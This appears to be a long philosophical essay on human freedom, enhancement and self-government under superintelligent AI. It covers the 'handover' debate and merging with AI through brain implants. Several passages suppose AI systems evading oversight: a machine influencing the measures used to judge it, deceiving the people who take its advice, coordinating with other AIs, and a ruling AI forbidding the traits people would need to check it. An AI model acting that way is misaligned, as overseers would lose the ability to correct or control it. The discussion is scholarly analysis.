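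The story is also about enhancement, since the technology that transformed these people also corrupted their desires. A watchful superintelligence could notice the gradual shift in goals that Yudkowsky feared people would miss. But it would then decide which new desires were corrupt and which were only unfamiliar. An ordinary person from 1800 might have thought most of today's desires were decadent. Someone who wants the freedom to choose their own traits has particular reason to be wary of optimal freedom, because the machine would be judging those choices.

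Luck also draws on an argument by the philosopher Anca Gheaus about parents. She argues that parents dominate their young children, and that removing this power would also remove the intimacy and care children need. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children, only that domination is sometimes acceptable. But courts can remove children from cruel parents, and children eventually grow up, while people living under a superintelligence might have neither protection.

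Luck cautiously concludes that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, that would not be because it reduced people's freedom, provided it was the right kind of agent and tried to leave them as free as it could. Luck isn't particularly confident that it would be.

### Whether control requires comparable ability

Sparrow doesn't consider whether people might enhance themselves. Enhancement could affect his argument because domination depends on a lack of control, and people with better minds might be able to keep control. The argument that they couldn't needs the further premise that people can control a power only if their abilities are roughly comparable to those of whoever holds it. Even enhanced people may fall far behind machines, in which case this premise, if true, would mean that they couldn't keep control.

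Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government have always taken for granted that citizens can follow the reasons their rulers give, notice abuses and judge results. Every ruler so far has been human, so nobody needed to state the assumption. To test it, Rost looks first at institutions in which weaker or less expert people oversee stronger ones.

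| Stronger party | How others check it | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Legislators question its officials, compare inflation with the target and can replace its leaders | Results that outsiders can measure |
| European Commission | Member states, the European Parliament and the courts can block or overturn many of its acts | Officials and judges who can follow a proposal |
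| Roman dictator | The office lasted six months at most and existed only to preserve the constitution | A community whose good opinion he needed |

Each of these checks can work without equal skill. Few legislators could set interest rates well, but all of them can see when prices have doubled. Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC, had full authority over the city, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. If the premise means that overseers must be as good at the job as those they oversee, these cases refute it. Overseers need to be able to recognise a bad result and have the means to act on it.

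The checks also have weaknesses. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed European law on the right to strike and other collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission cited a lack of support from governments, and under the rules it could have proceeded despite the parliaments' objections. Rost adds that Roman-style emergency powers tend to expand when the people around the ruler can no longer enforce the limits.

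Rost thinks the checks on a superintelligence would fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still look at the inflation figures and dismiss the governor. But overseers who can't understand a machine's explanations probably also can't tell whether its results are good or whether a punishment has worked. The machine might even influence the measures they use to judge it.

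Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks misses one abuse in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one abuse in 125. If they all depend on the same ability of the overseers, and fail whenever that ability does, all three will miss one abuse in five.

Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand a machine. Its reasoning may be *opaque*, meaning that they lack the tools to see it, though researchers may be able to build those tools. Or it may be *incomprehensible*, meaning that no human mind could follow it even if every step were visible. COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin courts use to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes, was opaque only because the company that made it wouldn't reveal how it worked. It was a simple statistical model, and one study found that it did no better than untrained volunteers. Much of what people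 can't understand about present AI may also be opaque rather than incomprehensible.

Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty, under a constitution that lets people suspend or dissolve it. The arrangement fails four of Rost's six tests for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures, the tendency of the machine's role to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. Fixing the other two, legitimacy and domination, would take new political theory, because no existing theory explains how people could contest the decisions of something that outperforms them at everything.

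Rost answers the objection that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reach this verdict by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on them, so the tests don't reject everything. That is a fair answer for the tests as a whole, but the result on domination follows almost directly from the assumption that the machine could get around any attempt to override it. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that ability. A brilliant prisoner can stay locked up for life if the walls are thick and the guards don't listen to him. However, people would build a superintelligence in order to listen to it, and Pettit counts deception as a form of interference. A machine that could only talk might still have a great deal of power over the people who took its advice.

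### How the weak control the strong, if they can

Citizens already live with a state that none of them could match in power. Pettit thinks they can control it together by denying it three powers: to keep them inside its borders, to single out individuals as it likes, and to choose its laws without regard to their views. They do this through constitutional rights, independent courts, elections and protest. If the government builds a prison next to my house, I should have good reason to think that I was unlucky under fair rules, and that those rules would have led to the same decision even if no official had been hostile to me.

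Simpson argues that this arrangement defeats itself. To control the state, the people have to be strong enough to resist it, which also makes them strong enough to crush any individual. Each citizen would then be dominated by everyone else instead of by the state. If Simpson is right, freedom as Pettit defines it is impossible, so a superintelligence couldn't take it away, and Sparrow's argument would lose much of its force.

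Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, since only their goodwill protects him. His next example is a Dalit, a member of the group that Hindu society once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this, but everyone in the village now rejects the caste system. Only their new convictions stop them from attacking him, so on Pettit's theory he is still unfree, because a change of heart in the powerful doesn't make anyone free.

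Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who are each willing to act together can't do so unless they also have a plan and know that the others are willing. For example, any two of the people who live beside a park could attack a woman who jogs there every evening. But two strangers who would both like to attack her don't know about each other, and asking around would be risky, so they don't dominate her unless they find each other. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that if one of them ordered a Black customer out, the rest would back him up, so they dominated that customer even if nobody said anything.

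The same reasoning explains how the people can control a state without dominating one another. Elections give citizens a shared plan for removing a government, but they have no shared plan for ruining a particular person. Pettit compares them to drivers, who follow shared rules for avoiding collisions but have none for attacking cyclists.

This is a good answer for joggers and voters, but it is less convincing for three masters who live in the same house and could easily agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave might have good reason to fear them, but they call it a fear that the masters will come to dominate him, not a sign that they already do, a distinction that would give the slave little comfort. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its standard of protection is too vague for anyone to be sure.

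Their reply doesn't make a single superintelligence less threatening, because it wouldn't need an accomplice. Rost suggests that several with different goals might keep one another in check. Suppose there are three, and any two of them could overpower humanity together. On Lovett and Pettit's account, they don't dominate people as long as they lack either a plan or the knowledge that the others are willing to take part. But machines that exchange messages in milliseconds could acquire both almost immediately. For as long as the machines existed, people would depend on being able to keep them from coordinating.

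A superintelligence's benevolence could weaken human control. Lovett and Pettit say that citizens lose control of a government when it frightens them, and also when they are so comfortable that they stop caring what it does. A benevolent superintelligence wouldn't frighten anyone, but it might make people that comfortable. After fifty years of excellent medicine and no serious problems, few people might remember how to switch it off or see any reason to practise.

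Simpson thinks freedom always depends partly on *civic virtue*, the willingness of people with power to restrain themselves. If that is true of other people, the good character of a superintelligence might also contribute to people's freedom, and Sparrow would be wrong to call the effort to make AI friendly a distraction. But Simpson claims only that virtue is necessary, so his view doesn't imply that people could safely do without courts, elections or a way to turn the machine off.

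### What enhancement would add

If people can control a machine without matching its ability, enhancement might still help them keep that control. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so overseers could be much less capable than a machine and still catch its mistakes. Better memory and reasoning would let them follow longer arguments and find more errors in them.

How much enhancement would help depends on how far people are behind the superintelligence. Moderate gains from embryo methods would make people as able as today's most gifted much more common. If today's best experts could almost keep up with a superintelligence, a hundred thousand more of them might be enough to keep up. If its reasoning were incomprehensible in Rost's sense, the extra experts wouldn't understand it either. Some researchers think repeated embryo selection could eventually produce people more able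 than anyone who has ever lived. Such people might follow some reasoning that nobody can follow now, but machines might be even further ahead by then.

Enhanced overseers would also have power of their own. If a million enhanced people could check the machine's work and eight billion others couldn't, the eight billion would have to trust the million to tell them the truth. If the enhancement was moderate, the gap between the two groups would be fairly small, and the overseers would still need sleep, have one vote each and could be imprisoned. The methods legislators use to oversee central banks might therefore work. Rival teams could check the same results, and the public could dismiss overseers who lied.

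But those methods assume that the overseers have only their own abilities. If they controlled the superintelligence, they could use its power against everyone else, and Agar's fear of posthuman rule would apply far more strongly to them than to any enhanced neighbour. The public would need a way to dismiss them that they couldn't block, even with the superintelligence's help.

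## Shaping one's own life in a world run by AI

Suppose a kind superintelligence governs the world and the public never finds a way to dismiss it. It might still let people change their bodies and minds however they liked. They would then have *personal self-determination*, meaning that each person chooses their own traits and way of life. But they would lack *collective self-government*, in which a people decides its future together, for instance by making laws and replacing its rulers.

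People can already have a say in government without full control over their own lives, and the reverse. A Canadian nurse who lives in Tokyo can't vote in Japan's national elections, but she chooses her own job, religion and friends. A Japanese citizen can vote, but the majority may still ban a treatment he wants. The nurse's case suggests that people can shape their own lives without any say in government. However, she relies on Japanese voters and courts to restrain that government, and she can go home if they fail. In a world run by AI, no voters would restrain the government for her, and she would have no other country to go back to.

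### Hangers-on in paradise

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined such a world in his books about the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilisation in space. Its human citizens live for centuries, release drugs from glands in their heads, and can gradually change sex by willing it. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where people live, which leaves people free for love affairs, games and mountaineering. The citizens have more than the morphological freedom Sandberg asks for, because the Culture also gives them the means to use it.

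Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay, "Amputation of Destiny", that these people have still lost something. He compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where the lion Aslan does the important work and the four human children become hangers-on in their own story. Humans in the Culture are likewise hangers-on of the Minds, and the Minds' kindness doesn't answer this complaint. Yudkowsky thinks that beings with human emotions shouldn't have to compete on equal terms with minds that do everything better.

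He suggests two remedies. Designers could exclude superintelligences, or they could give the lesser minds a different emotional make-up so that being overshadowed didn't bother them. The second remedy might suit beings who don't exist yet, but people who already exist would have to remove their own objection to being overshadowed by using their freedom to change themselves. Their contentment afterwards would prove as little as that of someone on a drug that removes the wish to stop taking it.

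The first remedy is compatible with superintelligence. In "Free to Optimize" (2009), Yudkowsky prefers a world with better rules, which people can understand and plan around, to a world with a deity they can pray to. If a machine always caught every climber who fell, climbers would still choose their own mountains and reach the top by their own effort. If the machine instead decided each morning who was ready to climb, their plans would depend on its assessment of them.

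Novels are weak evidence about this, since a life can be pleasant to live and dull to read about. Most people aren't main characters today either. A baker in Porto has no influence on world affairs and may not want any. Yudkowsky could answer that the baker's daughter might still become prime minister or cure a disease, while an ordinary child in the Culture can't grow up to do a Mind's job. This makes the loss greater for humanity than for most individuals. Julian Huxley, who wanted the whole species to transcend itself, would have had more reason to object than someone who only wanted to choose their own traits.

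### Purpose when nobody needs to do anything

Bostrom takes up the individual's problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he assumes that technology has solved every practical problem. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work and people turn to hobbies and self-improvement, from deep redundancy, in which many of those activities also lose their practical point. People don't need to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brains.

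People in that world could change their own traits almost at will, but they would have lost many of the usual reasons for doing so. Nadia, the barrister, would have no professional use for a better memory if machines argued every case. People would also feel less pressure to enhance. The colleagues who competed for a bonus had to consider taking the drug because refusing could cost them money, but that pressure would end if their jobs no longer existed. People could choose perfect pitch simply because they loved music. That would suit a transhumanist who values self-expression, but it would disappoint one who wanted to be useful.

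Bostrom thinks plenty would still be worth doing. People could enjoy pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and adopt goals that require their own effort. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with her own swing, so a robot can't do it for her. Other people can also give someone a purpose. If a bride wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't take his place. Chess is some evidence for this view, because people still enjoy playing it even though computers have long been unbeatable.

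Politics is harder to preserve in this way. People hold elections to decide what happens. If a more capable ruler lets through only the laws it agrees with, the voters are like pupils on a school council, who can debate freely but whose decisions stand only if the head teacher agrees.

### The argument for handing over

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, an essayist widely read in Silicon Valley, published "Against Against Handover", a defense of *handover*, in which humanity deliberately gives AI the final say over its collective future. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, explains that Alexander separates this from *successionism*, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even at the expense of human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. *Handoverists* put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs, which reliably have the goals people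 want them to have, might look after those interests better if they were in control.

Alexander treats government as a service. People want peace, fair courts and working roads, and a fully aligned AI might provide them better than politicians do. On this view, insisting on human rulers is like choosing a worse surgeon because he is local. Alexander describes five possible arrangements, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thinks Alexander favours the fifth, "God", in which people, once convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

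The comparison with a service is persuasive for road repair, since few people care who does it, but less so for deciding what a country should become. If part of the value of that decision lies in people making it themselves, a better decision-maker cannot provide that part.

People could vote for a handover, which would make it an act of self-government. But if it were permanent, it would be their last such act, and it would bind descendants who never had a vote. A permanent handover would be a collective version of the slavery contract that divides libertarians. A handover that people could cancel would avoid this problem, but it would leave them with the final say, so it wouldn't really be a handover.

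### Who holds power in AI 2040

The most detailed plan for reaching such a future is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. Its main storyline, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make AI research public, put nearly all advanced chips in data centres that both countries can inspect, and raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause development when AIs are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

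The scenario is meant to prevent rule by a few people as well as rule by hostile machines. The AI Futures Project expects that even if a company aligned its AI, a tiny group or one person would control the world's only army of superintelligences. Plan A therefore lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a scenario in which people give AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. Alexander wrote small parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself in the summary.

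| Decision | Who makes it after the handover |
|---|---|
| Day-to-day policy | Human leaders, such as the American president |
| Whether to launch nuclear missiles | Aligned AIs, which control the missiles and can refuse |
| When it is safe to build superintelligence | The AIs, even if they want to wait until 2100 |
| How to settle conflicts between AIs with different values | Probably the AIs, by bargaining that people can't follow |
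| What humanity does in the rest of the universe | Superintelligences and human governments, in consultation |

Alexander's reason is that the main dangers left by then would come from people, who might stage a coup, break the treaty or start a nuclear war. An AI that only refused to launch missiles would take little power from ordinary voters, but these AIs would decide much more than that. He says they would "continue to let humans run the policy layer", and if human government continues because the AIs allow it, the AIs have the final say.

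In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors accepted a still larger role for AIs. A reader had asked about the scenario's rules against slavery and torture in space, which depend on hard questions such as what makes an experience bad. The author replied that AIs might be able to solve nearly all the philosophical problems, and that by this stage "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". They conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

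In Alexander's summary, every citizen receives a yearly payment that starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Dale Carrico wanted a basic income so that people could turn down a job that required a drug. This payment would let them turn down any job and buy many enhancements. Plan A would give people much more control over their own lives, but the AIs would decide whether people could govern themselves collectively.

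### Consent, and the lack of a better plan

Teslo, a scientist and writer, met supporters of handover when she moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026. One man building AI at a large company told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of handover. The figure is her own impression, not the result of a survey.

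Her main objection is that most of humanity hasn't consented to such a regime, and she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under it. A worldwide referendum could provide consent, but it wouldn't explain what democracy would mean afterward. She also asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. This is a serious problem for Alexander, whose argument is about a *fully* aligned AI. If people wrongly believed an AI was fully aligned, they might give it power they could never take back.

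Teslo also sees no satisfying answer to how people would stay useful to one another once machines had permanently displaced human labour. Bostrom's account offers a partial answer, since the brother who sings at his sister's wedding is useful to her in a way no machine can be. But such occasions can't fill a whole life, and many people now feel needed mainly because of their work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also lists the writer Jack Despain Zhou among those who oppose a handover. Mowshowitz dislikes the idea too, but thinks the alternatives people suggest are worse or too unstable to last. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence at all.

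Mowshowitz discusses an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz answers that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Competition is one reason human control might not last. Suppose two rival firms use equally good AI, but one lets it make decisions in an hour while the other waits a month for a committee. The second firm will be under pressure to abolish the committee, even if everyone on it opposes handing decisions to AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" similarly says, in a message Mowshowitz quotes, that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal.

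Mowshowitz's conclusion could change if someone came up with a better arrangement, and he says he would welcome one. His conclusion doesn't show that people could agree to stop. A supporter of Plan A could accept nearly everything he says and still prefer a slow handover, arguing that no ban would last for ever.

### What the executives said

The dispute reached a wider public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees agree.

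Mills linked this view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Those remarks concern particular kinds of decision, and a hospital can let AI choose a patient's dose without letting it choose the government.

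Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts it went through full corporate approval.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is clearly desirable in many cases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his previous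 remarks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in November, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Neither named Anthropic, but Mills presented their words as a rebuke to the view she had reported there. Altman's statement supports human control in general but doesn't specify which decisions people should keep.

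Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that one can reasonably infer Amodei's support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, by contrast, found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements. Williams may be right about what Amodei privately expects, but Amodei has said that AI should not govern.

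His distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible but could become hard to maintain. If AI drafts the budget, runs the power stations and designs the next AI, ministers may keep the legal right to overrule it but not know how to manage if they did.

### The traits an AI forbids

Suppose a ruling AI lets everyone adopt any trait except those it judges dangerous. Leo, who lives under it, has stopped ageing and given himself perfect pitch. He now asks for the skill to design deadly viruses, and for a mind good enough to follow the AI's reasoning and find mistakes in it. The AI refuses both requests. It denies him the better mind because people who could outwit it might break the peace it keeps.

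Few people would object to the first refusal, since an elected government would probably refuse it too. The AI might be sincere about the second, and might even be right, but it has forbidden the trait people would need to check its judgment, including its judgment about which traits are dangerous. If it allows 998 traits out of 1,000, Leo has far more choice than anyone alive today, but he still can't tell whether it was right about the other two.

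Under Alexander's "God" arrangement, Leo should accept the refusal because a fully aligned AI has made it. Yet the refusal removes one way for people to discover that the AI isn't fully aligned. Under Plan A, whether Leo can have his new mind depends on which layer of government controls enhancement. If it belongs to the policy layer, a human parliament could allow it. But the AIs might decide that a mind able to outwit the guardians of the nuclear missiles belongs in the sovereignty layer, as the missiles do.

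Amodei's distinction seems to allow an AI to screen Leo's application under a law that voters had written, but not to write the law. Teslo would ask who had agreed to let the AI decide. Yudkowsky prefers rules that people can plan around, which favours a published list over private verdicts on each applicant. Leo could plan his life around the list, though he still couldn't change it. Sparrow would object even if the AI had granted both requests, because Leo would still have needed its permission. Luck could accept a refusal if it was made for the right reasons.

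Suppose that an elected parliament forbids the same two traits. Leo has the same options as before, and with one vote among millions he has almost no chance of changing the law alone. But he can argue in public, find allies and go to court, and later voters can correct the list if it is wrong. These protections would matter little if the AI never made a mistake and its aims never changed.

In *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026), the economist Jakub Growiec asks whether AI might at first leave people free in areas that matter less to it, and only later narrow that freedom. If a parliament expanded the list of forbidden traits from two to two hundred, voters could remove it from office, but if the AI did so, Leo and his neighbours could only ask it to reconsider.

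Some people might also use their freedom to prevent themselves from ever changing again. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant asks what would stop religious believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever, and thinks the practice would spread by imitation. Another suggests a global rule against permanent commitments unless people have some awareness of what they are giving up. Such a rule would limit people's choices now to preserve their ability to choose later. If Leo's sister wants to make herself unable to doubt her religion, either the AI or other people must decide whether to stop her, and she could vote against those who stopped her only if they were people.

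The value of Leo's remaining freedom depends on what he wanted it for. DeGrazia thinks of people as writing their own life stories, and Leo can still write most of his. Max More wants people to use technology to take intelligent life beyond its human form. For someone with that ambition, perfect pitch would hardly make up for a ban on becoming intelligent enough to challenge the AI.

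## Merging with AI as a way to keep up

Someone who doesn't want to live under a far more capable machine could try to become part of one. People in Silicon Valley call this "the merge", and they use the phrase for at least three different things.

| Version | What happens to the brain | What connects the person to the AI | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI closely | Nothing | Eyes, ears, voice and hands | Yes |
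| Linking the brain to AI through a BCI | It stays, with a device in or near it | Electrodes, ultrasound or something similar | Only in early forms, mostly for patients in trials |
| Uploading, or running the mind on a computer | Software replaces it | Nothing extra, since both are software | No |

Sam Altman has described three forms of merging with AI. In *The Merge*, an essay from 2017, he writes that people could put electrodes in their brains or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that the "full-on-crazy version" was mind uploading, and that he would love it.

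Using AI closely doesn't make a person its equal. Advocates who want people to keep pace with AI therefore put their hopes in brain-computer interfaces and, in the long run, uploading. Unlike relying on a chatbot, uploading could be impossible to reverse, because the uploaded person may have no brain to go back to.

### The advocates' reasoning

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil argued that computers improve exponentially while brains stay much the same, so the artificial part of a merged mind would eventually do nearly all the thinking. His later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. He expects this to make AI an extension of people instead of a competitor.

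Kurzweil has since become an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to build such a connection, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). Subsense wants people to inhale tiny particles that could read and stimulate neurons under a magnetic cap. It has tried parts of the method on mice.

Altman argues that if two species both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict. He therefore thinks humans can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with AI. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

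Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, worries most about how slowly people communicate with AI. He told Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* that typing with two thumbs is so slow that AI will act independently of people, and that the more separate it is from them, the more likely it is to turn on them. A fast enough link would make AI feel like part of the person. Without such a link, people would be left behind, perhaps as something like a house cat, though he added that this would be a good outcome. He wants billions of linked people to decide the future together.

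Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will become far more capable than any human who isn't linked to it.
2. People who stay separate from it will be at its mercy.
3. A fast enough link would make the AI part of the person.
4. An AI that is part of a person acts on that person's will.
5. So people who merge can keep pace with AI and stay in control of it.

The recent pace of AI progress supports the prediction about its capability, and Sparrow's argument supports the claim about being at its mercy, at least for a machine that people can't control. The dispute about merging is mostly about what a link could achieve and whose will the combined system would follow. The argument for merging also holds only if AI with no human attached is no more powerful than merged people. None of the three men shows that it would be, and companies could go on building such AI.

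### What has changed since 2017

In January 2026, Altman's BCI company, Merge Labs, came out of semi-secrecy with $252 million in funding. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the money came from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. Merge aims to read activity across most of the brain with ultrasound, which reaches centimetres deep, while electrodes reach a few millimetres. Special proteins in the neurons would strengthen the signal. The company hasn't said how it would get the proteins there, but gene therapy is the likely method, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

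Alex Blania, another founder, told Core Memory that such a device is as important as human-level AI, because it would make the technology meaningful to people. He said the work would probably take many years. Merge plans to begin with patients and eventually sell to everyone.

On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay and with Altman's interest in uploading. Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that proposed a fatal process for preserving customers' brains in the hope that someone could upload them later. A brain implant would clearly augment a person, but philosophers dispute whether an upload augments the original person or replaces them, so Altman's statement may not rule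 out uploading.

Musk's language has changed more. In August 2014 he wrote, in a post quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took him to mean that machines should replace humans. He didn't write that, and people could send superintelligence into space and carry on living on Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still warns about the dangers of AI. But in 2017 he wanted people to keep a role, and a bootloader has none once the main system is running.

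Two weeks later, Musk went further in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a translation on the Chinese business site Huxiu, he thinks people can't expect to control machines that far exceed them. He expects such machines to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them without ruling them. As a safeguard, he proposes giving AI a love of truth and enough curiosity to find humans interesting. If that is his view now, he no longer expects a faster link to keep people in charge.

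### The speed of the link and the speed of thought

Elon Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that people communicate at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He said an AI that can send trillions of bits per second would get bored waiting for a person to respond and find the conversation "like talking to a tree".

His figure is about right. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at roughly five bits a word, produces 80,000 bits, or just under one bit per second. But that average includes the hours she spends asleep, listening or thinking about what to say, when a faster link wouldn't make her say more.

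*Living Together* (2017) gives Musk's premise better support. It compares how much a system computes with how much it can communicate. The ratio is about 10 for a computer and about 10 million billion for a human, so people can share only a tiny fraction of what goes on in their heads. On this view, increasing how much the brain can communicate could help a great deal.

However, most of what a brain computes, such as how to balance the body, recognise faces and move the tongue, is not something a person is trying to express. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) found a rate of about 10 bits a second in tasks that use quite different parts of the body. If the hands or mouth were the main limit, tasks that barely use them should go much faster. According to Scientific American, they call the feeling that a mind holds far more thought than it can express "the Musk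 illusion".

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains how complicated behaviour could require few decisions. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few real decisions a second, such as which face to turn. Reflexes, practised movements and the cube's mechanism do the rest, which is the part a brain-computer interface could speed up.

An implant that read the brain better would also give its user more to confirm. As Jiang points out, a word can be active in someone's brain because she is about to say it, because she has just read it, or because she is trying not to say it. An implant that picked up all of these words would need her to confirm which ones she meant to say.

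*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites the objection that the estimate holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. A person linked to a machine might therefore steer a robot body very fluently. But telling a superintelligence what to do takes deliberate thought, so the objection doesn't help Musk much. Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that nobody has measured. If they do, a better link could transmit it.

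Musk conceded to Wait But Why that a faster link wouldn't close the gap between human and computer thinking, though he called it "directionally correct". That is a good reason to build better implants, but it doesn't show that they would be enough for people to keep up with AI.

mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, makes the point with a comparison. Bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours, so they take in and send out information at similar rates. They can't do algebra because their brains are organised differently, and "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". An advocate can answer that a bonobo linked to an AI would have algebra available. But then the AI would be doing the algebra, and it is unclear what the bonobo would contribute.

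### What the human part would do

Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, each of which takes an AI one second and a person 1,000 seconds. The person insists on approving every step. Checking a step is easier than doing it, so each approval takes only 100 seconds, including ten spent reading the screen and clicking.

| Arrangement | Time for the whole project |
|---|---|
| The person does everything, without sleeping | 11.6 days |
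| The AI works and the person approves every step | 28 hours |
| The same, with an implant that removes the reading and clicking | 25 hours |
| The person approves once every 100 steps | 33 minutes |
| The AI works alone | 17 minutes |

Merging makes this person ten times faster. But the AI would be a hundred times faster still without her, because it spends nearly all of the 28 hours waiting for her. Making the AI ten times faster would save only 15 minutes. The implant saves only three hours, because she spends most of each approval thinking.

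A firm that keeps her in this role will lose to one that doesn't, unless her approvals are worth the wait. If the AI makes one ruinous mistake in every thousand steps and she catches it, the 28 hours are justified. But as the AI improves, its mistakes become rarer and harder for her to see, and eventually she adds only delay. Something like this happened in chess. In the years after computers first beat the world champion, a person working with a program could outplay the program alone, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament that included grandmasters who also used computers. By most accounts, a human partner now adds little or nothing.

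Governments could require human approval by law, and some customers would pay for it, as they pay for handmade shoes. But every country would have to keep such a law, or work would move to places without one.

If she approved only once every 100 steps, she would have one second of attention for each step, so she would not examine most of what happens.

Musk suggests a different role for people, as a "source of will". He divides the brain into a limbic system, which supplies drives such as hunger and lust, and a cortex, which works out how to satisfy them. The cortex serves the limbic system although it is much more intelligent. He hopes AI could be a third layer that serves both.

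This is the strongest part of Kurzweil's case because it avoids the problem of speed. If the person in the example spends 100 seconds setting the goal and does nothing else, the project takes about 18 minutes and she is at little competitive disadvantage. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a merged mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, but that needn't matter if the biological part decides what the artificial part is for.

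But the person now has to trust the AI to pursue her goal faithfully through many steps she never sees, which is the alignment problem that merging was supposed to help solve. The cortex serves the limbic system because the two evolved together in one body and die together, while an AI could keep running without its human. Even the cortex sometimes overrides the limbic system, as when someone diets. Musk qualifies his claim that AI might try to make the limbic system happy by adding that this would be "in a benign scenario".

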